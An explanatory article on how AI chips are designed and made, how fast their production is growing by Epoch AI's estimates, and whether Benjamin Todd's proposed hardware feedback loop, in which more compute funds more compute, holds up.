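# Growth in AI chip production and the hardware feedback loop

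## AI chips, how they are made, and the argument that their growth feeds itself

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence models run on, which consists of enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions, many done at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has its Trainium series. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

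Some forecasters argue that this growth feeds itself through a hardware feedback loop. More chips make AI more useful, and more useful AI earns more money and does more work, both of which go into making more chips. Chips and the computing time to run them already account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown. Whether the loop can sustain itself depends a good deal on what the chips do, who makes them and how.

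### What the chips compute

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers set during training. To produce a piece of output, a chip multiplies incoming numbers by the parameters and adds up the results, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them in parallel. GPUs already had this layout because drawing graphics requires similar arithmetic. TPUs are more specialised. Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made* that Google tailored them to deep learning operations, whereas Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also have features for other jobs, such as genomics.

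AI chips do the same arithmetic for training and inference. Training produces a model. The chips process a huge amount of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters a little at a time to improve its output, often for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model each time someone asks a chatbot a question or sets an AI agent to work. A company pays for training once per model and for inference as long as anyone uses it. Training alone took an estimated 10,000 Nvidia V100s for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and reportedly 25,000 of the later A100s for GPT-4 in 2023.

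Researchers measure AI computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed, while FLOP measures the total work in a task. Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2022, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Using fewer bits per number makes the chip faster but the arithmetic less precise. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At peak 8-bit speed, that much work would take one H100 about 8,000 years, or 100,000 of them about a month. Real clusters run well below peak speed, so they would take longer.

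AI chips differ so much in speed that the number shipped is a poor measure of their computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, takes a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips. (It uses the "dense" figure, which excludes the speedup from skipping zeros.) Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, an A100 as about 0.32, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.67. Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts their computing power at 2 million H100e.

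H100e is a rough measure because it is based only on the arithmetic speed in a chip's specifications, and a chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of 20 H100s sharing a model of 1.6 trillion parameters. The arithmetic for one pass through the model takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, but reading every parameter from memory takes about 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators recover much of the loss by handling many users' requests in one pass. Still, memory can matter as much as arithmetic speed, and H100e leaves it out. An H200 counts as one H100e even though it has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with the H100's 80. Since November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* collection has included a separate index for inference that also accounts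 for memory and the links between chips.

### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia designs the B200, a chip from its Blackwell generation that began shipping in late 2024, and other companies manufacture it. The designers start from a list of requirements, write an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and use specialised software to turn the model into a physical layout of transistors and wires, simulating and correcting their work repeatedly along the way. The layout has to suit a particular manufacturing process, so the factory gives the designers the technical details of that process beforehand. Grunewald and Phenicie report that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer.

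The design files then go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. The layout becomes a set of photomasks, which work like stencils, one for each pattern the chip needs. The factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and project a mask's pattern onto it. They then develop the coating to open gaps in it, etch away the material under the gaps, and wash off the rest of the coating. The fab repeats this cycle, first to form the transistors and then to build the metal wiring above them, and the whole process takes hundreds of steps. Each step treats the entire wafer, so trillions of transistors form together.

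Printing the finest patterns on a chip requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print with it, and one machine can weigh 165 tons.

Manufacturers cut the finished wafer into logic dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the chip's arithmetic. Testing weeds out the defective ones. A lithography machine can print only about eight square centimetres in one exposure, which limits the size of a die. Nvidia gets around this limit by joining two dies of nearly the maximum size. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown of a B200 from a Supermicro server, found two such dies and eight stacks of memory from the South Korean firm SK Hynix.

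That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component of an AI chip. Its makers stack memory dies and run vertical connections through the silicon so that data can reach the processor quickly. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron produce nearly all of it. Micron makes its HBM at fabs in Taiwan and Japan. All three companies ship the finished stacks to TSMC.

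TSMC then has to join the logic dies to the memory, a step called advanced packaging, using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the logic and the HBM sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with far denser and shorter connections than conventional packaging allows. The B200 uses a variant in which small silicon bridges replace the single large interposer. All of TSMC's CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC also makes Blackwell wafers near Phoenix, Arizona, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, they travel roughly 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging before the chips can come back to an American data centre.

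After final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, the packaged chips go to assemblers such as Foxconn and Wistron, which build them into servers and racks. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre needs roughly twice the power of its chips once cooling and other equipment are included. In mid-2026, the largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of was Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion.

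Google's TPUs are made in much the same way. Google designs them with Broadcom, TSMC makes the logic dies and packages the chips, and the memory comes from the same three suppliers. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025. US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain. For everyone else, output can grow only as fast as the scarcest of these inputs.

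### Growth factors and doubling times

Writers on AI chips give growth rates sometimes as a yearly factor and sometimes as a doubling time, and converting one into the other takes one line of algebra. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year is *g<sup>t</sup>* times its starting size after *t* years. It has doubled when *g<sup>t</sup>* = 2, that is, when *t* = ln 2 / ln *g*. In months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

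For *g* = 2.5, the recent annual growth factor for computing power sold per quarter, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 9 months. For *g* = 3.3, it is about 7 months. The 3.3 is an earlier Epoch AI estimate of growth since 2022 in the total capacity of all chips delivered so far, while the 2.5 covers only new chips. Over three years, a quantity grows by a factor of about 16 at the 2.5 rate and about 36 at the 3.3 rate.

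Conversely, a doubling time of *D* months means a yearly growth factor of 2<sup>12/*D*</sup>. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is a yearly factor of 1.32, or growth of about 30% a year.

### The argument for a feedback loop

In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd (2026) assumes that AI will keep improving until it can do open-ended work as a "digital worker", and asks what would follow. One possibility is a software loop, in which AI systems doing research improve the algorithms they run on while the number of chips stays the same. Todd thinks the evidence for the hardware loop is stronger, but he suggests that loops of this sort may take five to 20 years to transform the world, while the software loop might take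 months. His case for the hardware loop rests on five premises.

1. Production of AI chips roughly doubles every year. Todd starts from Nvidia's accounts, in which data-centre revenue more than doubled in each of the last three years. Chips also deliver over 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so he puts growth in the computing power produced at more than 2.6 times a year. The total available, he reckons, is roughly doubling annually.

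2. Doubled compute serves both inference and training. About half of all AI chips do each job today, by Todd's estimate, so twice the total means twice as much for both. Twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies of a model: if the world's chips could run 270 million AI workers one year, they could run 540 million the next. Twice the training compute makes each of those workers more capable and more efficient.

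3. AI revenue then more than doubles. Twice as many AI workers should earn almost twice as much, and because they are also better workers, they should earn more than that. Todd sees this happening already. Frontier AI companies have been increasing their computing power by about 3–4 times a year and their revenue by about 4–5 times. He grants that competition and a declining need for additional AI both pull the other way, but thinks that neither has been strong enough so far to cancel the effect.

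4. Doubled revenue buys more than twice the compute. Here Todd relies on the history of the semiconductor industry. From 1971 to 2011 investment in semiconductors (his note specifies research effort) rose 18 times, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about a million times. From an economics paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues he derives an average for the industry: each doubling of investment brought 2.5 doublings of computing power, a factor of 2<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 5.6.

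5. AI labour will speed up chip-making. If a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and can do a knowledge worker's job, it might bring in $20 an hour, or even $200. Todd expects that chip production would then attract trillions of dollars, and that AI companies would set hundreds of millions of AI workers to accelerating it. He adds in a note that expansion also gets harder as the quantities grow, with electricity as his example.

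Under the third and fourth premises, each doubling of revenue pays for more than a doubling of compute, and each doubling of compute brings in more than a doubling of revenue, so every round of growth is larger than the one before. So far, the loop requires only paying customers and companies that reinvest. The fifth premise also requires AI that can do the work of the people who design chips and expand their production.

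Todd does not expect this feedback loop to continue forever. He writes that without capable robots, there will eventually be too little useful work for disembodied intelligence to do. By then, everyone might already have the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking each small decision, and one more chip would earn less than it costs to make.

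## How fast production is growing in units, computing power and money

Todd's argument assumes that production of AI chips roughly doubles every year. Whether that is true depends a good deal on whether production is measured in units, computing power or money. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold slightly fewer AI chips than a year earlier, but their combined computing power was almost three times as high, and buyers paid about 50% more for them in total.

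### One year of Nvidia's sales

The chip counts are estimates from a quarterly table that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100s and H200s and 274,000 H20s, all from its Hopper generation. The H20 is a much slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. Because each H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, the 1.07 million chips had a combined computing power of 0.83 million H100e.

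A year later Nvidia had mostly switched to Blackwell. It sold 347,000 B200s and 541,000 B300s (an upgrade with more memory), along with 127,000 H100s and H200s and 17,000 H20s. Because a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, these 1.03 million chips had the computing power of 2.37 million H100e.

Part of this gap comes from how Nvidia defines a chip. A Hopper chip has one logic die, while a Blackwell chip has two. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, but according to Epoch AI's account of its methods, he was counting dies, so the total was three million chips. Counted in dies, Nvidia's output rose from 1.07 million to 1.92 million. Each Blackwell die is only about 1.26 times as fast as an H100, so most of the difference in speed between the two generations of chip comes from the second die.

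The table below also shows spending, from a later Epoch AI analysis of what AI chip buyers get for their money. The table's last column compares the first three quarters of each year, because a single quarter can be misleading.

| Nvidia's AI chips | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Growth factor | Growth factor, first three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged chips | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97 | 1.25 |
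| Logic dies | 1.07 million | 1.92 million | 1.80 | 2.03 |
| Computing power | 0.83 million H100e | 2.37 million H100e | 2.85 | 2.86 |
| Spending, in 2025 dollars | $26 billion | $40 billion | 1.52 | 1.62 |

The number of chips almost exactly doubled in 2025 if each die counts as a chip, but not if each packaged product does. The fall in the third quarter also had a lot to do with China. The US government blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025, and excluding the H20, Nvidia's unit sales rose 28%.

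Google's sales followed the same pattern. Over the first three quarters, its TPU shipments rose 31% in units and 4.2-fold in computing power, as the TPU v6e, which counts as 0.93 H100e, replaced the v5e, which counts as 0.2. For Nvidia, Google, AMD and Huawei together, units rose from 4.9 million to 6.3 million, or 29%, and computing power rose 2.9-fold. (Amazon is missing from this sum because Epoch AI later cut its Amazon estimates sharply.)

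Nvidia sold about three times as many AI chips in 2024 as in 2023 (3.8 million, up from 1.3 million), and the computing power it sold also tripled. Most of its chips in both years were Hoppers, so the increase in computing power came mainly from selling more chips. In 2025, most of the growth came from a better chip.

Computing power is more relevant to the feedback argument than the number of dies, because it comes closest to determining how many AI workers the chips can run. The number of dies still matters because TSMC has to make and package each one.

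### How Epoch AI gets from revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not how many chips of each model it sold. Epoch AI therefore works backwards. It starts from the "Compute" part of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which leaves out the cables and switches that Nvidia sells as networking equipment, and takes 95% to 99% of it as hardware sales. It then divides the money among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They said, for instance, that Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025. The last step is to divide by a price:

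chips sold = compute revenue × the model's share of that revenue / price per chip

Price is the least certain of these numbers. Nvidia rarely publishes prices, big customers negotiate discounts, and some buyers get a complete server while others get a bare chip. The assumed price affects estimates of how many chips were sold. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue up to October 2025 to the H100 and H200, which would be about five million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

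Huang disclosed that Nvidia had sold four million Hoppers and three million Blackwell packages outside China by that October, which allows a rare check on the result. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million Hoppers, which is slightly too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, which is about 15% too low. Epoch AI suggests several possible explanations, including that it assumed too high a price for Blackwell, but does not settle on one.

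If Epoch AI missed the same share of Blackwell chips in every quarter, Nvidia sold about 1.19 million chips in the third quarter of 2025. That is 12% more than a year before, rather than 3% fewer, but still far from double. Computing power would have grown by a factor of about 3.3 rather than 2.85.

An error that stays the same from year to year distorts growth estimates less. If Epoch AI set every price 10% too high, all its chip counts would be too low by about the same proportion, and the growth rate would not change. The Blackwell error matters because it affects one generation but not the one before.

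Epoch AI has less data on the other companies. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which reports revenue from AI semiconductors as a whole. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that Broadcom's executives have put custom chips at roughly 65% to 70% of that revenue, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion out of $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Epoch AI estimates Google's portion, and estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of its components and Broadcom's profit margin. AMD disclosed that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it does not regularly report them separately from its ordinary server processors.

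Huawei discloses so little that Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. Epoch AI's researchers used roughly 800,000, partly because SemiAnalysis gave much more detail. They think the official number may cover only chips made entirely within China.

Amazon's Trainium2 shows how wrong such estimates can be. Two data centres built for the AI company Anthropic were known to hold about 1.3 million of the chips together, and You and colleagues guessed that this was around half of all Trainium2s, which gave an estimate of 2.5 million. After Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI cut the estimate to about 1.4 million in March 2026, according to its log of revisions. The log also records an upward correction from January 2026. Experts had told Epoch AI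 that Google moves to new TPU generations faster than Epoch AI had assumed, so it raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%. A mistake about which model a company was selling can change the estimate of computing power a lot while barely affecting the count of chips.

In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The intervals for Nvidia are narrower. For the B300 in the third quarter of 2025, for example, the interval runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, with a central estimate of 541,000.

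The database also leaves out several smaller makers, including Intel, Cerebras and Groq, as well as the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. It starts in 2022 for Nvidia but only in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia's and Broadcom's financial quarters do not match the calendar, so Epoch AI spreads their sales evenly over time, which blurs sudden jumps. The database counts delivered chips, some of which are not switched on for months.

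### Why the growth estimates run from 2.3 to 3.3

Epoch AI has published several growth rates over the past two years. They measure different things and, more importantly, cover different years, so they are not competing estimates of a single rate.

The oldest estimate covers only Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of Nvidia's chips in service grew by a factor of 2.3 a year between 2019 and the end of 2024, with a 90% interval of 2.2 to 2.5. It started with a list of large AI clusters, which covered only about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre chip sales by value, and scaled the list up to match Nvidia's revenue. This assumes that the missing clusters had the same mix of chips as those on the list. Epoch AI also subtracted chips that had probably failed, assuming an average life of five years. The growth rate stayed between 2.3 and 2.4 when it tried lifespans of three and nine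 years, other rates of price decline, and other delays between sale and first use.

That estimate measures the installed stock, which responds slowly to a surge in sales because it still includes older chips. It also uses 16-bit speed instead of the 8-bit speed used in H100e. For both reasons, it isn't a growth rate for production.

The 3.3 figure, from January 2026, is closer to that. Epoch AI presents it in a headline as growth in total available computing capacity, but calculated it from the H100e that all the tracked companies sold in each quarter since 2022. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those sales over time, which assumes that sales grow by the same factor every year. The slope gave a best estimate of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

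Data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in the first quarter of 2024, which makes sales appear to jump. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal, saying these makers accounted for less than 10% of production at that point. But its January 2026 table gives them about 25% of the computing power sold in that quarter. Amazon made up more than half of that share, and Epoch AI has since reduced its estimate for Amazon, so the true share was probably a good deal lower. Still, adding the three makers partway through the series may have raised the fitted growth rate somewhat.

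*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, revised the estimate in October 2026. It found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. Epoch AI attributes that growth to a rush for training and inference capacity after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with Nvidia's new H100 supplying most of the capacity.

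Because of this surge, the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Nvidia's quarterly sales were nearly flat during 2022, at about 71,000 H100e in the second quarter and 77,000 in the fourth. By the fourth quarter of 2023 they had reached 450,000. A straight-line fit over the whole period averages a flat year, a year of very fast growth and two years of more moderate growth. If, to simplify, sales grew sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, they would be 37.5 times as high at the end. The constant yearly factor that gives the same result is the cube root of 37.5, or about 3.3, although no year in the example grew at that rate.

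This is also why 2.5 can lie outside the earlier interval of 2.7 to 4.1 without contradicting it. The interval measures the uncertainty in a single growth rate, assumed constant over the whole period, so it does not allow for a change in the rate partway through.

For forecasts, 2.5 is probably the better starting point, because the 2023 surge began when the industry was small. According to Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent less than $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Another sixfold year from that level would require chip manufacturing on a far larger scale.

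Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, meaning that ordinary fluctuation could have produced it. Nvidia has also only recently begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which is a reason to expect a dip around now. It had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so all of its growth up to then had to come from Blackwell and older chips.

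The quarterly numbers are too uneven to show whether growth is slowing. Growth of 2.5 times a year means about 26% a quarter. In the first three quarters of 2025, the computing power of Nvidia's sales grew by 37%, 12% and 25%, so the second quarter alone would have wrongly suggested a lasting slowdown. The 2.9-fold rise for four makers between 2024 and 2025 is above the average of 2.5 that Epoch AI now reports for a period that runs into 2026. That would fit a slowdown in the most recent quarters, although later revisions to the sales data could also explain some of the difference.

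### The latest figures for Google's chips

A single quarter can also overstate growth, as Google's TPUs show. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled to two million H100e. Computing power grew faster than chip numbers because Google was moving to more powerful models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, say this jump helped sustain the overall trend of 2.5 times a year.

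Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in that quarter, which implies around 485,000 in the previous one. Epoch AI's table from January gives an estimate of 781,000 for the third quarter of 2025. If that older estimate still stands, the recent jump was largely a recovery from a temporary drop, and quarterly shipments hardly changed over the year. The computing power of the TPUs shipped rose from 0.8 million to two million H100e, a factor of 2.5, which matches the industry-wide trend.

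Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue grew much faster than TPU computing power. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that it was $16.7 billion in the company's third fiscal quarter of 2026, 3.2 times the figure a year earlier (an increase of 221%). But that revenue also includes networking chips and products for other customers. One of those customers is OpenAI, whose chip Broadcom began shipping that quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

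### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Almost everything above relies on H100e, which compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The choice of 8 bits usually makes little difference, because a chip can normally process about twice as many numbers when they are half as long. The B300 seems to be an exception. It counts as about 2.5 H100e, but as nearly four H100s in Epoch AI's analysis of spending, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles at a time. The figures probably differ because Nvidia gave the B300 extra speed at 4-bit arithmetic, which H100e ignores. H100e therefore understates the growth in 2025 for companies that run their models in 4 bits, but not for those that need 8.

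Some of the specifications are themselves uncertain. Published figures for the 16-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant, so You and colleagues used the whole range in their estimate.

A larger problem is that H100e makes no allowance for memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li applied Epoch AI's separate inference index to its sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If AI labour drives the feedback loop, the capacity to run agents is the more relevant measure, and H100e seems to understate its recent growth considerably. However, this result covers only one year and one kind of work, and it does not mean that computing power for training grew faster than 2.6-fold.

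Prices for the H20 suggest the same weakness. Chinese buyers paid around $12,000 for a chip that counts as 0.15 H100e, or about $80,000 per H100e, while an actual H100 cost about $25,000. Export controls left these buyers with few alternatives, which must explain part of the premium. But it is hard to believe they would have bought over a million H20s at that price if 8-bit speed were all that mattered.

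### Nvidia's revenue and Todd's estimate

Todd calculates his 2.6 from revenue and computing power per dollar, without using chip counts. Nvidia's yearly data-centre revenue doubled three times in a row, and computing power per dollar grows 30% a year, so he multiplies 2 by 1.3.

Revenue is a poor measure of how many chips a company makes. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, spending on Nvidia's AI chips rose by about half, while the number of packages fell slightly and the number of dies rose 80%. A B300 costs around $43,000 and an H20 around $12,000, so revenue can climb because customers switch from the H20 to the B300. Nvidia could also raise its prices during a shortage and report higher revenue from the same output. Todd's second factor is meant to correct for this. The method works as long as that factor reflects what buyers got for their money in the years in question.

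His first factor is only partly right. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $47.5 billion in the next and $115.3 billion in the one after that, according to figures Epoch AI collected from Nvidia's accounts. Revenue thus grew 3.2-fold and then 2.4-fold. In the first three quarters of the following year, Nvidia took in $131.4 billion. To double its revenue again, it would have needed another $99 billion in the final quarter, but the previous three had averaged $44 billion. Epoch AI puts spending on Nvidia's chips in the last three months of 2025 at about $48 billion, which is too little for revenue to have doubled a third time.

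Todd's second factor, by contrast, is too low for 2025. His 30% is in line with the long-run trend across chip generations, but the average dollar spent on AI chips in 2025 bought 91% more performance than in 2024, because Blackwell took over so much of the market. Epoch AI's figures imply that spending across all makers rose 1.63-fold in 2025, which, multiplied by 1.91, gives about 3.1-fold growth in computing power. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 3.8-fold growth, from a 3.1-fold rise in spending and a 1.23-fold rise in performance per dollar. These figures use the measure that counts the B300's 4-bit speed, and growth in H100e was a little lower.

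An outside estimate of the market's size in dollars roughly agrees with Epoch AI's totals. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) puts the market for AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025, compared with about $51 billion in Epoch AI's figures for AI chips. TechInsights expects the market to grow by 35% a year in value to 2030 but by only 18% a year in volume.

Todd's figure of 2.6 holds up for 2024 and 2025, although he overestimated how fast Nvidia's revenue was growing and underestimated how much more computing power a dollar was buying. It is also very close to the 2.5 that Epoch AI now reports for the whole period since 2024. His statement that production roughly doubles every year is, if anything, cautious for computing power. Nvidia's output of packaged chips did roughly double in 2024, but not in 2025.

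## From yearly production to compute for training and inference

AI companies train and run their models on all the chips they have, including those from earlier years. The second premise of Todd's argument is that if this installed stock doubles, companies have twice as much compute for training and twice as much for inference.

### Production and installed stock

One equation connects annual production to the stock:

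stock next year = stock this year − retirements + next year's production

Suppose for now that no chip ever retires and that production grows by the same factor *g* every year. If this year's production is *P*, last year's was *P*/*g*, and the year before that it was *P*/*g*<sup>2</sup>. Adding up all the years gives

stock = *P* × (1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*<sup>2</sup> + …) = *P* × *g* / (*g* − 1)

The stock is always the same multiple of annual production, so it also grows by a factor of *g* each year. The newest year's chips make up 1 − 1/*g* of the stock, which is half if production doubles every year and 60% at the recent growth factor of 2.5.

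The actual stock has been growing a little faster than this. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold chips with a total capacity of roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The stock tripled that year, although the capacity added was only 2.7 times that of 2024. The formula assumes a long history of steady growth, but the industry was tiny before its 2023 surge, so the existing stock was small relative to new production. The difference should fade. If production grows 2.5-fold in 2026, about 33 million H100e will join the existing 20 million, and the stock will grow 2.7-fold. If production grows 2.5-fold again in 2027, the stock will grow just under 2.6-fold.

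The stock also keeps growing for a while if production stops growing. At *g* = 2.5, the stock equals 1.67 years of current production. After another year of production at the same level, it equals 2.67 years, which is 1.6 times as much. After a second year it equals 3.67, which is 1.38 times the previous year's stock. If spending stays flat instead, production still grows, because a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. The table shows how much the stock would grow each year under different assumptions, starting from steady growth of 2.5 times a year.

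| Year after growth stops | Flat production, no retirements | Flat production, chips last 5 years | Flat production, chips last 3 years | Flat spending, no retirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.38 |

### How long chips last and how soon they start work

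While production is growing quickly, how long chips last has little effect on total computing power. If production grew 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old would make up about 6% of all computing power, and chips more than five years old about 1%. This is why Epoch AI's estimate of growth in Nvidia's installed stock barely changed when it assumed average chip lives of three and nine years.

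Chip lifetimes matter much more once production stops growing, because the stock of chips can never exceed annual production times the number of years a chip lasts. The stock would level off at about three times its size when growth stopped if chips last five years, and at less than twice that size if they last three.

There is little evidence on which of these is closer to the truth. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's chips stay in use for several years, since the company reportedly rents most of them on long contracts. Most of the world's AI chips are too new to show how long they will last. Operators may also retire working chips to free up electricity for more efficient ones. An A100 server delivers about 0.4 H100e per kilowatt, an H100 server about 0.8 and a GB200 server about 1.4, based on the power figures in the same document. (The GB200 is Nvidia's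 B200 sold together with an ordinary processor.) A company short of electricity could therefore get about 3.5 times the computing power from the same supply by replacing its A100s with GB200s.

Chips also go into use some time after they are sold. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, for instance when Nvidia sells to a server maker. Epoch AI therefore assumes a total delay of 1.5 to 6 months.

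The delay between sale and operation greatly affects how much compute was running at any given time. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The delay has little effect on the growth rate, because if it is constant, the operating stock follows the same curve as cumulative sales, only later.

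### How AI companies divide their compute

Doubling the stock doubles both training and inference compute only if companies keep dividing it in the same way. OpenAI used more of its compute for research and development (R&D) than for inference in 2024, but divided it about equally between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its total compute rose about 4.5-fold over the year. If, for illustration, the share going to inference rose from a third to a half, inference compute would have grown 6.8-fold and R&D compute 3.4-fold.

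Anthropic still spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. So Todd's estimate that chips are split evenly between training and inference fits OpenAI in 2025 fairly well, but Anthropic less well. We have little evidence about the worldwide split, because many AI chips belong to companies that neither train nor run the most advanced models. Meta, for example, uses many of its GPUs to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

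R&D also includes much more than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs of its released models. A company with extra R&D compute can therefore improve its models by training bigger ones or by testing more ideas for training them better.

The division of compute could shift again if AI systems take over much of the research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company in 2027 will use 35% of its compute for experiments and 20% to generate training data. Running about a million AI researchers, each thinking at 50 times human speed, would take only 6%. If this is right, a company could have far more AI labour without using most of its chips for customer inference.

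### Why inference depends on memory

A language model handles a request in two stages. First it reads the request, which it can do for all the tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and stores intermediate results for each token in a cache. Then it writes its reply one token at a time. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and the cache from memory again. The speed of reading depends mostly on how fast the chips can do arithmetic, while the speed of writing depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can fetch data from memory.

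Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with about a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 GB200s. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. With 100 users at once, the formulas give about 150 milliseconds of arithmetic for the whole batch and about 920 milliseconds of moving data. Serving more users at once uses the chips more efficiently, but only up to about 870 users, where arithmetic and moving data take equally long.

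Real systems are slower than this. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is so low partly because it includes the time chips spend sending data to one another, which the formulas left out. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, while one GB200 has less than 190 gigabytes of fast memory, so several chips have to share the model. They exchange intermediate results for every token, and slow links between them delay them all.

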